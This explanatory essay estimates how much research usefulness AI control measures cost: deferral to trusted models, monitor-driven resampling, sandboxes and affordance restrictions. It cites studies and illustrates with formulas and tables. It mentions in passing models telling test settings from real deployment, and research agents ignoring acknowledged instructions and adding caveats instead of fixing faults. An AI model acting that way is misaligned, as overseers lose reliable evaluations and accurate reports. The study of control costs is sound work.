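# The usefulness cost of AI control measures in open-ended research

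## Research speedup, and the restrictions that may reduce it

AI control is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to get useful work from AI systems without assuming they are trustworthy. It relies on control measures, which are restrictions meant to keep a system's work safe even if the system is not trustworthy. For example, a developer might give some steps to a weaker model, or block an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) from accessing the internet. Such restrictions usually reduce the system's usefulness, meaning how much valuable work it delivers.

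The loss of usefulness matters a good deal in AI research because AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. Much of that help consists of short, well-defined jobs. Open-ended research is the harder case. It is long work with no fixed answer, and the agent has to choose experiments, run them and judge the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two attempts at such work, on questions from other researchers' papers. The agents reviewed the literature, proposed hypotheses and ran experiments that used hundreds of hours of processor time. They produced some minor findings but did not substantively answer the questions, and they committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

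### Why use an untrusted model at all

A trusted model is one that its developer is confident will not deliberately cause harm. It is usually weaker than an untrusted model, about which the developer lacks that confidence. The label describes what the developer knows, so an untrusted model may well be harmless, but the restrictions still make it less useful.

Testing has become a less reliable way for the developer to establish trust in the strong model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Testing is even less reliable for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for such tasks that, in limited internal use, showed new kinds of failure that the company's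 pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

The developer stands to gain the difference between the strong model and the best model it trusts. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured a similar difference. Researchers randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (code that trains an existing model further) run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. The pilot did not restrict Fable 5 or treat Opus 4.6 as a trusted model, and METR published the result as a lightly reviewed note. Still, if a gap of that size held for a developer whose trusted model was somewhat out of date,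 doing without the stronger model would slow its research considerably.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A follow-up with data to October, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These trades were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that research teams would be reluctant to fall back on weaker tools. Safety work could be affected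 too, since OpenAI hopes that automated research will also help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended.

### The restrictions

Deferral means giving a step to a trusted model instead of the untrusted one. A developer might defer only the steps where a harmful action would do the most damage, such as a change to security settings, and leave the rest to the stronger, untrusted model. The loss of usefulness depends on how many steps the developer defers and how much worse the trusted model does them.

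Resampling means discarding an action proposed by an untrusted model and asking the model for another. Typically, a monitor, which may be a trusted model, scores how suspicious each action is and flags high-scoring actions for resampling. If the untrusted model is harmless, every flag is a false alarm, and the discarded actions were often good ones.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what code running in it can access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word more broadly to mean limiting the ways an agent can directly influence the world. The agent keeps its full ability inside the sandbox, but anything it needs from outside has to arrive by an approved route.

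An affordance is something an agent can use, such as the internet, credentials, data or a computing cluster. An affordance restriction removes or narrows one of these. For example, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI had stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training. Most sandboxes also restrict affordances, but the effects of sandboxes and affordance restrictions on usefulness are still worth estimating separately, because a developer can withhold a password from an agent that isn't sandboxed, or give a sandboxed agent plenty of data.

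### What a restriction can cost

In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that safeguards "may reduce utility or increase cost". For research, these effects need to be divided further, because a restriction can require more compute, slow the work, lower its quality, or prevent the agent from doing some tasks at all. A study that records one of these effects will often miss the others.

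Of the ways control measures can slow research, their use of compute is the easiest to measure. A monitor has to process what the agent writes, and resampling means generating the same step twice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers, where inference means running a model that is already trained. The 20% applies only to the compute used to run the monitored agents, so it does not mean a 20% loss of research. If running agents took up 30% of a laboratory's compute, for example, monitoring all of them would take another 6% of the total. The damage to research would then depend on which experiments that 6% displaced.

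A control measure can delay research even when it uses little compute. An agent that waits overnight for a person to approve one command uses almost no compute but loses half a day. Developers can sometimes save time by using more compute. For example, they can ask the model for several candidate actions at once instead of one, so the agent avoids a wait if the monitor rejects the first.

Lower quality is harder to notice than delay. If a trusted model interprets an experiment and overlooks an anomaly that the stronger model would have caught, the project can stay on schedule but head in a worse direction. A study that only times the work would record no loss. This problem also arises in productivity research. In a randomised trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025, open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without, and some said the quality of the finished work differed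 between the two.

Restrictions can also prevent an agent from doing some tasks at all. For example, an agent without access to a cluster cannot run a large training experiment. Averages tend to leave out such tasks. In the same METR trial, some developers were less likely to complete tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of them. A restricted agent could likewise have a low average time per finished task because it had abandoned all the difficult ones.

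### Research speedup and retained speedup

Research speedup is how many times faster a research programme advances with AI than without it. It applies to the whole programme, so a tool that makes coding five times faster may yield a much smaller research speedup if other steps become bottlenecks. Retained speedup is the gain left under restrictions divided by the unrestricted gain:

retained speedup = (restricted speedup − 1) / (unrestricted speedup − 1)

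Subtracting 1 removes the progress that people would have made anyway. Without the subtraction, a restriction that eliminated the benefit of a threefold speedup would still appear to preserve a third of it.

In an illustration with invented numbers, a research programme would take twelve months without AI. A strong model speeds it up by a factor of 3 when unrestricted and 2.4 under control measures, while the trusted model alone speeds it up by a factor of 1.5.

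| Arrangement | Research speedup | Months needed | Retained speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Trusted model alone | 1.5 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Strong model, restricted | 2.4 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Strong model, unrestricted | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Retained speedup is (2.4 − 1) / (3 − 1), or 0.70. This is the right figure for measuring how much of the benefit of AI survives the restrictions. But the developer could already use its trusted model without the risk that the stronger one brings. Compared with the trusted model, the strong model's advantage is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 when unrestricted and 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9 when restricted, so the developer keeps only 0.60 of it. A programme that takes four months with the unrestricted strong model takes five with the restricted one. A company worried about a less cautious competitor would probably look at that extra month first.

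The benefit of using the untrusted model also depends on how strong the trusted model is. If only the trusted model's speedup in the illustration rose, from 1.5 to 2.2, retained speedup would still be 0.70, but the developer would keep only 0.2 of a possible 0.8, a quarter of the untrusted model's advantage over the trusted one. The developer might then reasonably wonder whether the untrusted model is worth the trouble.

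The measured speedup also depends on which tasks are counted, since people take on different work once they have AI. A note by METR (2026) separates the gain on the tasks someone did before AI, the gain on the tasks they choose once they have it, and the gain in the value of their output. In one of its examples, an engineer needs an hour to write a document with or without AI, but AI cuts the time for a pull request (a packaged change to a code base) from five hours to one. The engineer values a balance of the two, with value equal to the square root of the product of the two counts. The gain is then 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the model behind this ordering, which holds for people who divide their time well and correctly judge how much AI helps with each task.

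METR's example contains no restrictions. Suppose, again as an illustration, that control measures raise the time for a pull request with AI from one hour to two. The retained speedup is then 0.64 on the old tasks, 0.47 in value, and 0.38 on the tasks the engineer would choose in each situation. A developer could therefore honestly report keeping nearly two thirds of the gain or little more than a third under the same restriction, depending on the measure. Value is the closest of these measures to research progress, but also the hardest to measure. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

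### What kind of evidence exists

Some of the evidence comes from developers' descriptions of their own restrictions. These descriptions cover real research at full scale and give fairly precise figures for compute and delays, but they contain much less information about lost research. For example, OpenAI wrote that its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not estimate how much slower the research had become. The company also decides which figures to publish.

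Outside assessments help a little. METR spent August to October 2026 examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate is also hard to use in the formula above because Anthropic's staff already had AI tools in the earlier period, so it is not a baseline without AI. The wide range also makes retained speedup uncertain. METR did not study restrictions, but as an illustration, if one took 0.2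 off the speedup, retained speedup would be 0.33 at the bottom of the range and 0.90 at the top.

Productivity studies offer better comparisons, but mostly for work other than research. METR's first trial with experienced open-source developers, in early 2025, found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the trial that began that August, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these later figures unreliable and probably too low, because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Measuring how long tasks take without AI is therefore becoming difficult, which is one practical argument for comparing models with each other, as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research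 Task* does.

It is also the closest study to a controlled trial of this question, but it varied the model, not the restrictions, and used only one task, with a measurable answer and eight hours of human work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap for AI-assisted research in general, and the controlled studies it cites come from programming and customer support. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned control measures to agents on research lasting days or weeks.

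Some estimates of research speedup come from arithmetic models. Cunningham (2025), for instance, gives a formula for the total gain when AI speeds up only part of the work. Its inputs are the share of the work that AI speeds up, the size of that speedup, and how readily people can substitute the faster tasks for the slower ones. Such a model makes its assumptions easy to inspect and vary, but someone still has to estimate the speedup, and people are poor judges of it. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their own working time by 40 percentage points on average.

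## Why results on short coding tasks do not settle the cost for long research

Published tests on short, automatically graded coding problems have generally found that control measures can restrict an untrusted model while preserving much of its usefulness. That finding does not transfer directly to research lasting days or weeks. The relative loss of usefulness could be larger in a long project, because an interruption can damage accumulated work, or smaller, because there is usually some slack to absorb delays.

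### What a short coding task leaves out

In a typical short coding task, an agent reads a problem and writes a program, which an automatic grader checks against tests. The agent needs only a few actions and starts in a clean environment. Many tests of AI research skills also use automatic grading. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* surveys several, including RE-Bench, with seven research-engineering problems, and MLE-Bench, with 75 data-science competitions. These tasks are longer and harder than most coding problems, but the agent still has a fixed metric to improve.

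Research consists of many steps that depend on one another. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposed agenda on how people can direct research agents, warns that a single uncaught error can invalidate a whole branch of a project, and that the cause becomes harder to trace deeper in the branch. Control measures could introduce such errors. For example, an agent that is blocked from downloading a dataset might build a small substitute. If the substitute is unrepresentative, every later experiment that uses it suffers, and people might not notice for days. On a five-action coding task, the tests would probably expose a bad workaround within minutes.

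A long project also accumulates saved state, such as partly trained models, logs, half-finished code and notes on what has failed. Some jobs keep running while the agent does something else. If a monitor stops an agent halfway through a short coding task, the agent can simply start again, but in a long project it may first have to find out which jobs survived and which results are still valid.

Experiments also take time and money, so it matters when a delay happens. One agent in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* received an extra 24 hours and spent nine of them testing a new method, which failed, on three graphics processors. An agent with 24 hours left has time for two such experiments in a row, but a seven-hour delay would leave time for only one. A two-minute coding test cannot reveal the loss of an entire experiment.

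Open-ended research also has no known correct answer to check results against. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* distinguishes work towards a defined end point from exploration, in which a researcher picks a direction without knowing where it leads. No fixed signal shows that an exploration has gone off course, and someone has to compare the lines of work and decide which to abandon. In a coding problem these choices are already made, so coding tests cannot measure how a restriction affects them. For example, an agent that needs approval for large experiments but not for small ones might start to favour small ones, and could then learn less even if it finished everything it attempted.

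### How rare interruptions accumulate

Suppose, as an illustration, that control measures interrupt 1% of an agent's actions. If every action has the same probability p of interruption, independently of the others, the chance of at least one interruption in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

and the expected number of interruptions is n × p.

| Number of actions | Chance of at least one interruption | Expected interruptions |
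|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 10 |

If each action had a 1% chance of being interrupted, only about five tasks in a test of 100 five-action tasks would contain an interruption. The average result would mostly reflect uninterrupted work, and five cases are too few to show much about how well the agent recovers. Recovery is essential in a 1,000-action project. If a single interruption ruined whatever the agent was doing, about 95% of the short tasks would still succeed in avoiding one, but only about one in 23,000 long projects would.

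Interruptions affect one action in a hundred in both the short task and the long project, so if each takes the same few minutes, both lose the same amount of time per action, even though the project has more interruptions in total. The project loses more time per action only if each interruption wastes more time as work builds up, for instance because a running job has to start again. The time lost to each interruption therefore matters as much as the rate of interruptions, and it depends largely on how the developer handles flagged actions.

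Independence is a strong assumption, because a monitor that flags one command will probably flag similar ones. Suppose instead that actions come in groups of ten similar ones, and that the monitor interrupts every action in 1% of the groups and none in the rest. A 1,000-action project still has ten interruptions on average, but 37% of projects now have none and the others have at least ten. A five-action task that falls within one group has a 1% chance of being interrupted, down from 4.9%, but if it is interrupted, all five of its actions are.

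Clustered false alarms make it harder to predict how much usefulness a project will lose to control measures. They also make retrying less likely to help, since a similar action will probably trigger the same flag. But they may be easier to fix, because one correction to the monitor could remove a whole group.

The rate at which a monitor flags an agent's actions may also differ between short tasks and research. Solving a coding problem mostly involves editing and running a small program. A research agent also launches jobs on shared machines, moves data and changes configurations, which a monitor may reasonably treat as more suspicious. A developer that measured a 1% rate on coding problems would have to measure it again on research tasks.

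### The shape of research work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides frontier AI research and development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training jobs and hardware, analysing results, and communicating them. OpenAI used this taxonomy to classify the tokens (small units of text) that its researchers' coding agents processed in 2026. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring running jobs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. A short coding test represents the building phase fairly well but covers little of the work in most other phases.

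Agents are also much better at some of this work than at the rest. In its later update, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved code for running and serving finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives broader categories from the same update, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The cost of a restriction will depend on which of these tasks it affects. If a developer stopped agents from monitoring runs, people would have to take back work that agents usually finish alone, whereas people often have to step in already when agents launch runs.

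People often intervene in longer tasks. OpenAI found that they did so at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks and doesn't measure how long each intervention took, but such frequent intervention makes the effect of control measures harder to predict. If a researcher is already checking on an agent, approving a flagged action at the same time may take almost no extra time. But an agent that already needs regular help may need more if a control measure removes one of its tools, and the researcher may have other agents to supervise.

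By mid-October, over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. According to the article, OpenAI also cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Restrictions could change that choice too, and the success rate would then leave out the tasks that researchers no longer delegate.

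A much smaller case gives an idea of how many actions a long workload contains. Alzahrani (2026), in *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research*, counted the activity of AI agents in one physician-scientist's working environment over 115 days. The agents had lasting memory, files, scheduled jobs and specialised roles. The logs contained 75,671 records over 96 active days, including 2,385 tool calls and 18,596 tool-result messages. At the illustrative interruption rate of 1%, the agents would have been interrupted about 24 times if each logged tool call counts as an action, or about 186 times if each tool result does. The estimated number of interruptions can thus vary almost eightfold depending on how the software records an action.

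The same logs show how heavily such work relies on earlier context. Of the roughly 74 million tokens the agents' models processed over 25 days in May, 82.9% were cache reads, in which a model reuses text it has already processed, and only about 1% were new output. Alzahrani also counted 889 events involving failures, checks, corrections or safety rules, against 482 completed outputs. There were about nine such events per active day, so one or two more interruptions a day might not change the work very much. The comparison is rough, because Alzahrani found the events through keyword rules and was the environment's designer, user and analyst. The study also had no control group, and most of the work was in public health, teaching and software development.

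### Six days on unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents two questions from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. The agents therefore could not look up the findings, and the papers' authors could judge the agents' results in detail. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables have shifted beyond what it can handle.

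Each agent ran on Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credit for graphics processors. It had full access to a virtual machine and the open web, and it could start helper agents and request reviews from AI tools. The task was to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors graded the two papers on a six-point scale, giving the one on personas a 2 and the one on tables a 1, both clear rejections.

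The agents did nearly all of the engineering without help. For example, when a missing directory kept crashing four rented machines, the agent working on the table question found and fixed the problem. People had to patch one fault in the agent software. They also extended the deadline and asked for a clearer rewrite of each paper.

The agents' judgement was much weaker than their engineering. The agent on the persona question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, often on the basis of small or artificial datasets. It had more than 100 hours left but never changed course, and wrote a paper arguing that the approach could not work. The agents' own AI reviewers did not recommend acceptance in any of the 15 rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing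 their claims.

They also forgot or ignored instructions they had acknowledged, including limits on the length of the paper. This could make control measures reduce usefulness more on long projects than on short ones. An agent that forgets that a website or tool is off limits may keep making plans that rely on it, and lose time whenever it rediscovers the restriction.

Kirgis and colleagues did not test control measures, but their results suggest which kinds would have mattered. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, so a restriction that raised the cost of each action by a fifth would probably have changed their papers little. In a second test on the table question, by contrast, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days, though it failed in many of the same ways. It had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write the paper.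 For that agent, extra compute per action would have meant fewer experiments or less writing. The effect of a control measure on usefulness could therefore vary widely between agents working on the same question.

This study does not show that restrictions have little effect on usefulness in open-ended research. If an unrestricted agent does not help a project at all, its speedup is 1, so restrictions have no gain to reduce and the formula for retained speedup divides by zero. A better agent that used its six days well would produce a gain that restrictions could reduce. Even the agents in this study might have sped up human researchers who chose the direction and left the engineering to the agents, but the test did not measure this.

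The study has other limits. It covers only two questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Both models now have stronger successors.

### How long agents can work unaided

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argued that OpenAI's internal data show agents working unaided for much shorter stretches than benchmarks suggest. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. From January to July, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes. At the same success rate, METR had estimated three hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on METR's coding tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Naam extrapolated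 about four hours from a general capability index, which is about 16 times the figure from OpenAI's research.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam acknowledges that the comparison is between different kinds of tasks. Some of the gap comes from how people measure task length. He explains that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. He also notes that tests with automatic grading favour clear-cut tasks. Using newer data, he put the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time at nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools.

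If Naam is roughly right, agents are unusually reliable on the benchmark tasks used to test control measures. In real research, restrictions would affect an agent that already fails or needs help quite often. They might cause additional failures, or they might mostly delay tasks that would have failed anyway. Naam did not study restrictions, so we cannot tell from his figures which would happen.

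The 80% standard also makes the agents look less capable of long work than they are. If a longer task were a chain of 16-minute pieces, each with an independent 80% chance of success, agents would complete about 19% of two-hour tasks and 4% of four-hour tasks. OpenAI's October estimate for tasks of two to four hours was 46%. Agents may repair many of their errors when they have more time, or their failures may be concentrated in tasks that would go wrong at any length, such as those with unclear instructions. In either case, multiplying short-task success rates overstates how often agents fail on longer tasks, and it may also overstate how often restrictions cause failures on those tasks.

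Agents that can complete only short tasks unaided could also speed up research a lot, because people can correct them and combine their work. The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* contrasts Naam's argument with METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Both could be right, in which case much of the loss from control measures would depend on how they affect the way researchers and agents work together. A test in which the agent works alone would not measure that loss.

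### Why long projects may lose less

Research actions often take longer than coding actions, and this alone can make interruptions relatively cheaper. Suppose that 1% of actions are subject to an interruption and that each interruption takes an hour to resolve. For a coding task with five actions in ten minutes, the average delay is three minutes, or 30% of the task. For a project with 1,000 actions in six days, the total delay is ten hours, or 7%. In general,

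relative delay = interruption rate × delay per interruption / average time per action

The number of actions cancels out. These figures are invented, but research agents do spend much of their time waiting for experiments, which is the reason for the difference. Some interruptions would fall within that waiting time and cause no delay. The advantage disappears if interruptions are much more disruptive in long work. If each one set the project back half a day, ten would add five days to the original six.

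A long project also gives the agent time to recover. Kirgis and colleagues have some evidence of this from a fault in the agent software, which forced 14 session resets in the table project and five in the persona project. The agent lost some of its accumulated context each time, but they saw no difference between the two projects in the quality of the papers or in the kinds of failure. The agents could still read their project files after a reset, which suggests that good records make interruptions less harmful. The evidence is weak, because the projects had different questions and both papers were poor enough that any harm from the resets would have been hard to see. A reset also leaves the agent free to continue with its plan, whereas a blocked action may force it to find a new one.

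Parallel work can also reduce the effect of delays. A researcher with 16 agents can turn to the others while one waits for approval, and the programme slows down only if the other agents need the missing result. But more agents also cause more interruptions. If 1% of actions lead to an interruption, 16 agents that each take 1,000 actions would produce 160 interruptions. If the same researcher has to resolve them all, waiting for answers could take more time than the parallel work saves. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* reports that researchers already have trouble managing a handful of agents.

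Extra time helps an agent most when it can recognize the setback. It can resume work after waiting six hours for approval, or rerun a job that crashed. A poor choice of direction is harder to recover from because nothing visibly fails. The agent on the table question did not reconsider its approach, despite having more than 100 hours to do so and receiving a series of negative reviews. If a control measure leads to a worse early choice, for example by having a weaker model make it, a longer deadline may do little to compensate.

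## Handing steps to a weaker trusted model

Deferral, unlike resampling, removes the stronger model from a step entirely, so the usefulness lost depends on how much worse the trusted model is and how much of the project relies on the result. Developers will probably choose which steps to defer based on how much harm a bad action could do, rather than how difficult the step is, so deferred work could range from copying a file to designing a large training run.

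### A project in which every step counts

In the simplest model of deferral, a project has n steps and succeeds only if every step does. Steps succeed or fail independently. The strong model gets a step right with probability s and the trusted model with probability t, and the developer defers a share d of the steps. The project's chance of success is

s^(n(1 − d)) × t^(nd)

Without deferral the chance would be s^n, so the fraction of it that survives is

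(t / s)^(nd)

Suppose the strong model succeeds at 99% of steps and the trusted model at 95%, and the developer hands 10% of steps to the trusted model.

| Steps in the project | Deferred steps | Chance of success without deferral | Chance with deferral | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 95.1% | 93.2% | 2% |
| 50 | 5 | 60.5% | 49.2% | 19% |
| 200 | 20 | 13.4% | 5.9% | 56% |

(Half a deferred step means that about every second task contains one.)

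A loss of 2% is also very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 2,300 five-step tasks with deferral and 2,300 without. For the 50-step project, about 300 runs in each group would be enough, though each run would cost far more.

A lower chance of success also slows research down. Suppose the team discovers a failure only at the end of a project and then starts again. A 19% lower chance of success would then mean 23% more time per successful project. A research speedup of 3 would fall to about 2.4, and retained speedup would be 0.72, even though the trusted model did only a tenth of the steps and worked just as fast.

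### Routine steps and hard ones

Average success rates hide large differences between steps. Suppose the five deferred steps in the 50-step project are routine, and the strong model gets each one right 99.9% of the time and the trusted model 99.5%. Deferring them reduces the project's chance of success by 2% in relative terms. If the developer instead defers the five hardest steps, which the strong model gets right 95% of the time and the trusted model 75%, the chance of success falls by 69%. The developer defers one step in ten in both cases, so the deferral rate alone is a poor predictor of how much usefulness is lost.

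Risky steps may often be hard. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeeded without help more than twice as often at monitoring training runs as at launching them. A cautious developer would probably be quicker to hand a trusted model the launch, which commits a lot of compute, than the monitoring. OpenAI measured these rates on its own frontier agents, and an older trusted model would presumably do worse.

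If neither the stronger model nor the trusted one can do a step, handing it to the trusted model sacrifices little usefulness, because people have to do it anyway. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one researcher credited Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with key insights. Another said that his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. If such contributions become common, discussing research ideas with an older model instead will sacrifice more usefulness.

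Deferral therefore reduces usefulness most on steps that the strong model can do and the trusted model cannot. These steps change with each new model, so a developer would have to estimate the loss again each time.

### Taking over in the middle

A trusted model that takes over one step of a long project may do worse than its usual success rate suggests, because it did not do the earlier work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page about the organisation's tests of AI agents, gives debugging a complex system as a typical task of several hours. Each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR also compares the people who attempt its tasks to new hires, and expects professionals who already know a project to be faster. A trusted model is in the same position as a new hire each time it takes over a step.

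Before the trusted model can take over a step, it has to read the project's record. It cannot use the strong, untrusted model's cache, and cache reads made up most of the tokens in the physician-scientist's agent logs, so each handover could add a lot of processing. If the record is too long for the trusted model, a person or another model also has to summarise it. The untrusted model could do this most easily, but the developer may not want the trusted model to rely on a summary the untrusted model wrote.

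The strong model then has to understand what the trusted model did, so a single deferred step involves two handovers. Suppose each handover has a 2% chance of causing a misunderstanding that ruins the project. Five deferred steps scattered through the project need ten handovers, which reduce the chance of success by 18%. Combined with the 19% reduction from the trusted model's lower success rate, the loss is 34%. If the five steps are consecutive, they need only two handovers, which reduce the chance of success by 4%.

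Developers could therefore lose less usefulness by handing the trusted model several steps in a row, but it would then have to work alone for longer. Good records would probably help more, and they may have helped after the session resets in the six-day research projects. In those projects, though, the same model resumed its own work, which is easier than taking over another model's.

### Repairs and dead ends

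The critical-steps model overstates the harm from errors that someone catches and repairs. Suppose someone repairs 80% of each model's errors before they do damage. The strong model's effective failure rate falls from 1% to 0.2% and the trusted model's from 5% to 1%, so the loss from deferring five steps in fifty falls from 19% to 4%. Deferring those steps adds only about one repair for every six projects.

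But in research, people and agents may not achieve such a high repair rate. TechRadar reports that work that OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of fixing them. If reviewers notice 80% of errors and agents properly fix only a quarter of those, the repair rate is 20%, and the illustrative loss is still 15%.

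Letting the trusted model try again may not help much, because failures are often not random. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If trusted models behave similarly on research steps, repeated attempts will fail on the same steps. But the developer could learn which steps the trusted model always gets right, and hand it those with almost no loss of quality.

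Many research steps are not critical. METR interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. If the trusted model makes a mistake while testing such an idea, the project may lose nothing. If only two of the five deferred steps in the illustration are critical, the loss falls from 19% to 8%.

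A trusted model can also make a good idea look bad. The team then records an ordinary negative result and moves on, and the project still appears to succeed. This loss would be nearly impossible to detect from a project's success rate, and it could easily be the most damaging kind in exploratory work.

### How far apart successive models are

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of the gap between a strong model and a weaker one. METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and then runs AI agents on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR (2026) gives the formula:

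chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons on a larger set of 228 tasks. Claude Opus 4 had a horizon of 101 minutes (confidence interval 58 to 170). Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released about six months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes (170 to 729), about 3.2 times as long. In March, METR fixed a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Even if the fix lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Opus 4's unchanged, the ratio would still be 2.5.

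The next table uses these horizons to give a rough idea of how much more usefulness is lost by deferring as steps get longer. It applies METR's formula to the January horizons with β set at 0.6, which makes the task length for 80% success a tenth of the length for 50%. It also assumes that a step in a project is like one of METR's self-contained tasks.

| Time a person needs for the step | Success with a 320-minute horizon | Success with a 101-minute horizon | Relative loss from deferral |
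|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% | 94% | 3% |
| 15 minutes | 86% | 76% | 12% |
| 2 hours | 64% | 47% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 44% | 28% | 36% |

The relative loss keeps growing, but the difference in percentage points peaks at about three hours and then shrinks as both models fail more often. The row for one-minute steps is the least reliable because METR's curve overestimates success on very easy tasks.

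A developer's trusted model could lag by more than six months, since trust may take time to establish. In METR's January data, time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, a model one year behind would have a horizon about one-seventh or one-seventeenth as long.

The same ratio between two time horizons does not always represent the same gap in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 both have horizons longer than 30 minutes, so the difference between them probably reflects a real gap in ability.

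Newer figures are larger but much less certain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at just under 12 hours. Without the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell to about seven hours. The journalist Timothy Lee noted in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR had also timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

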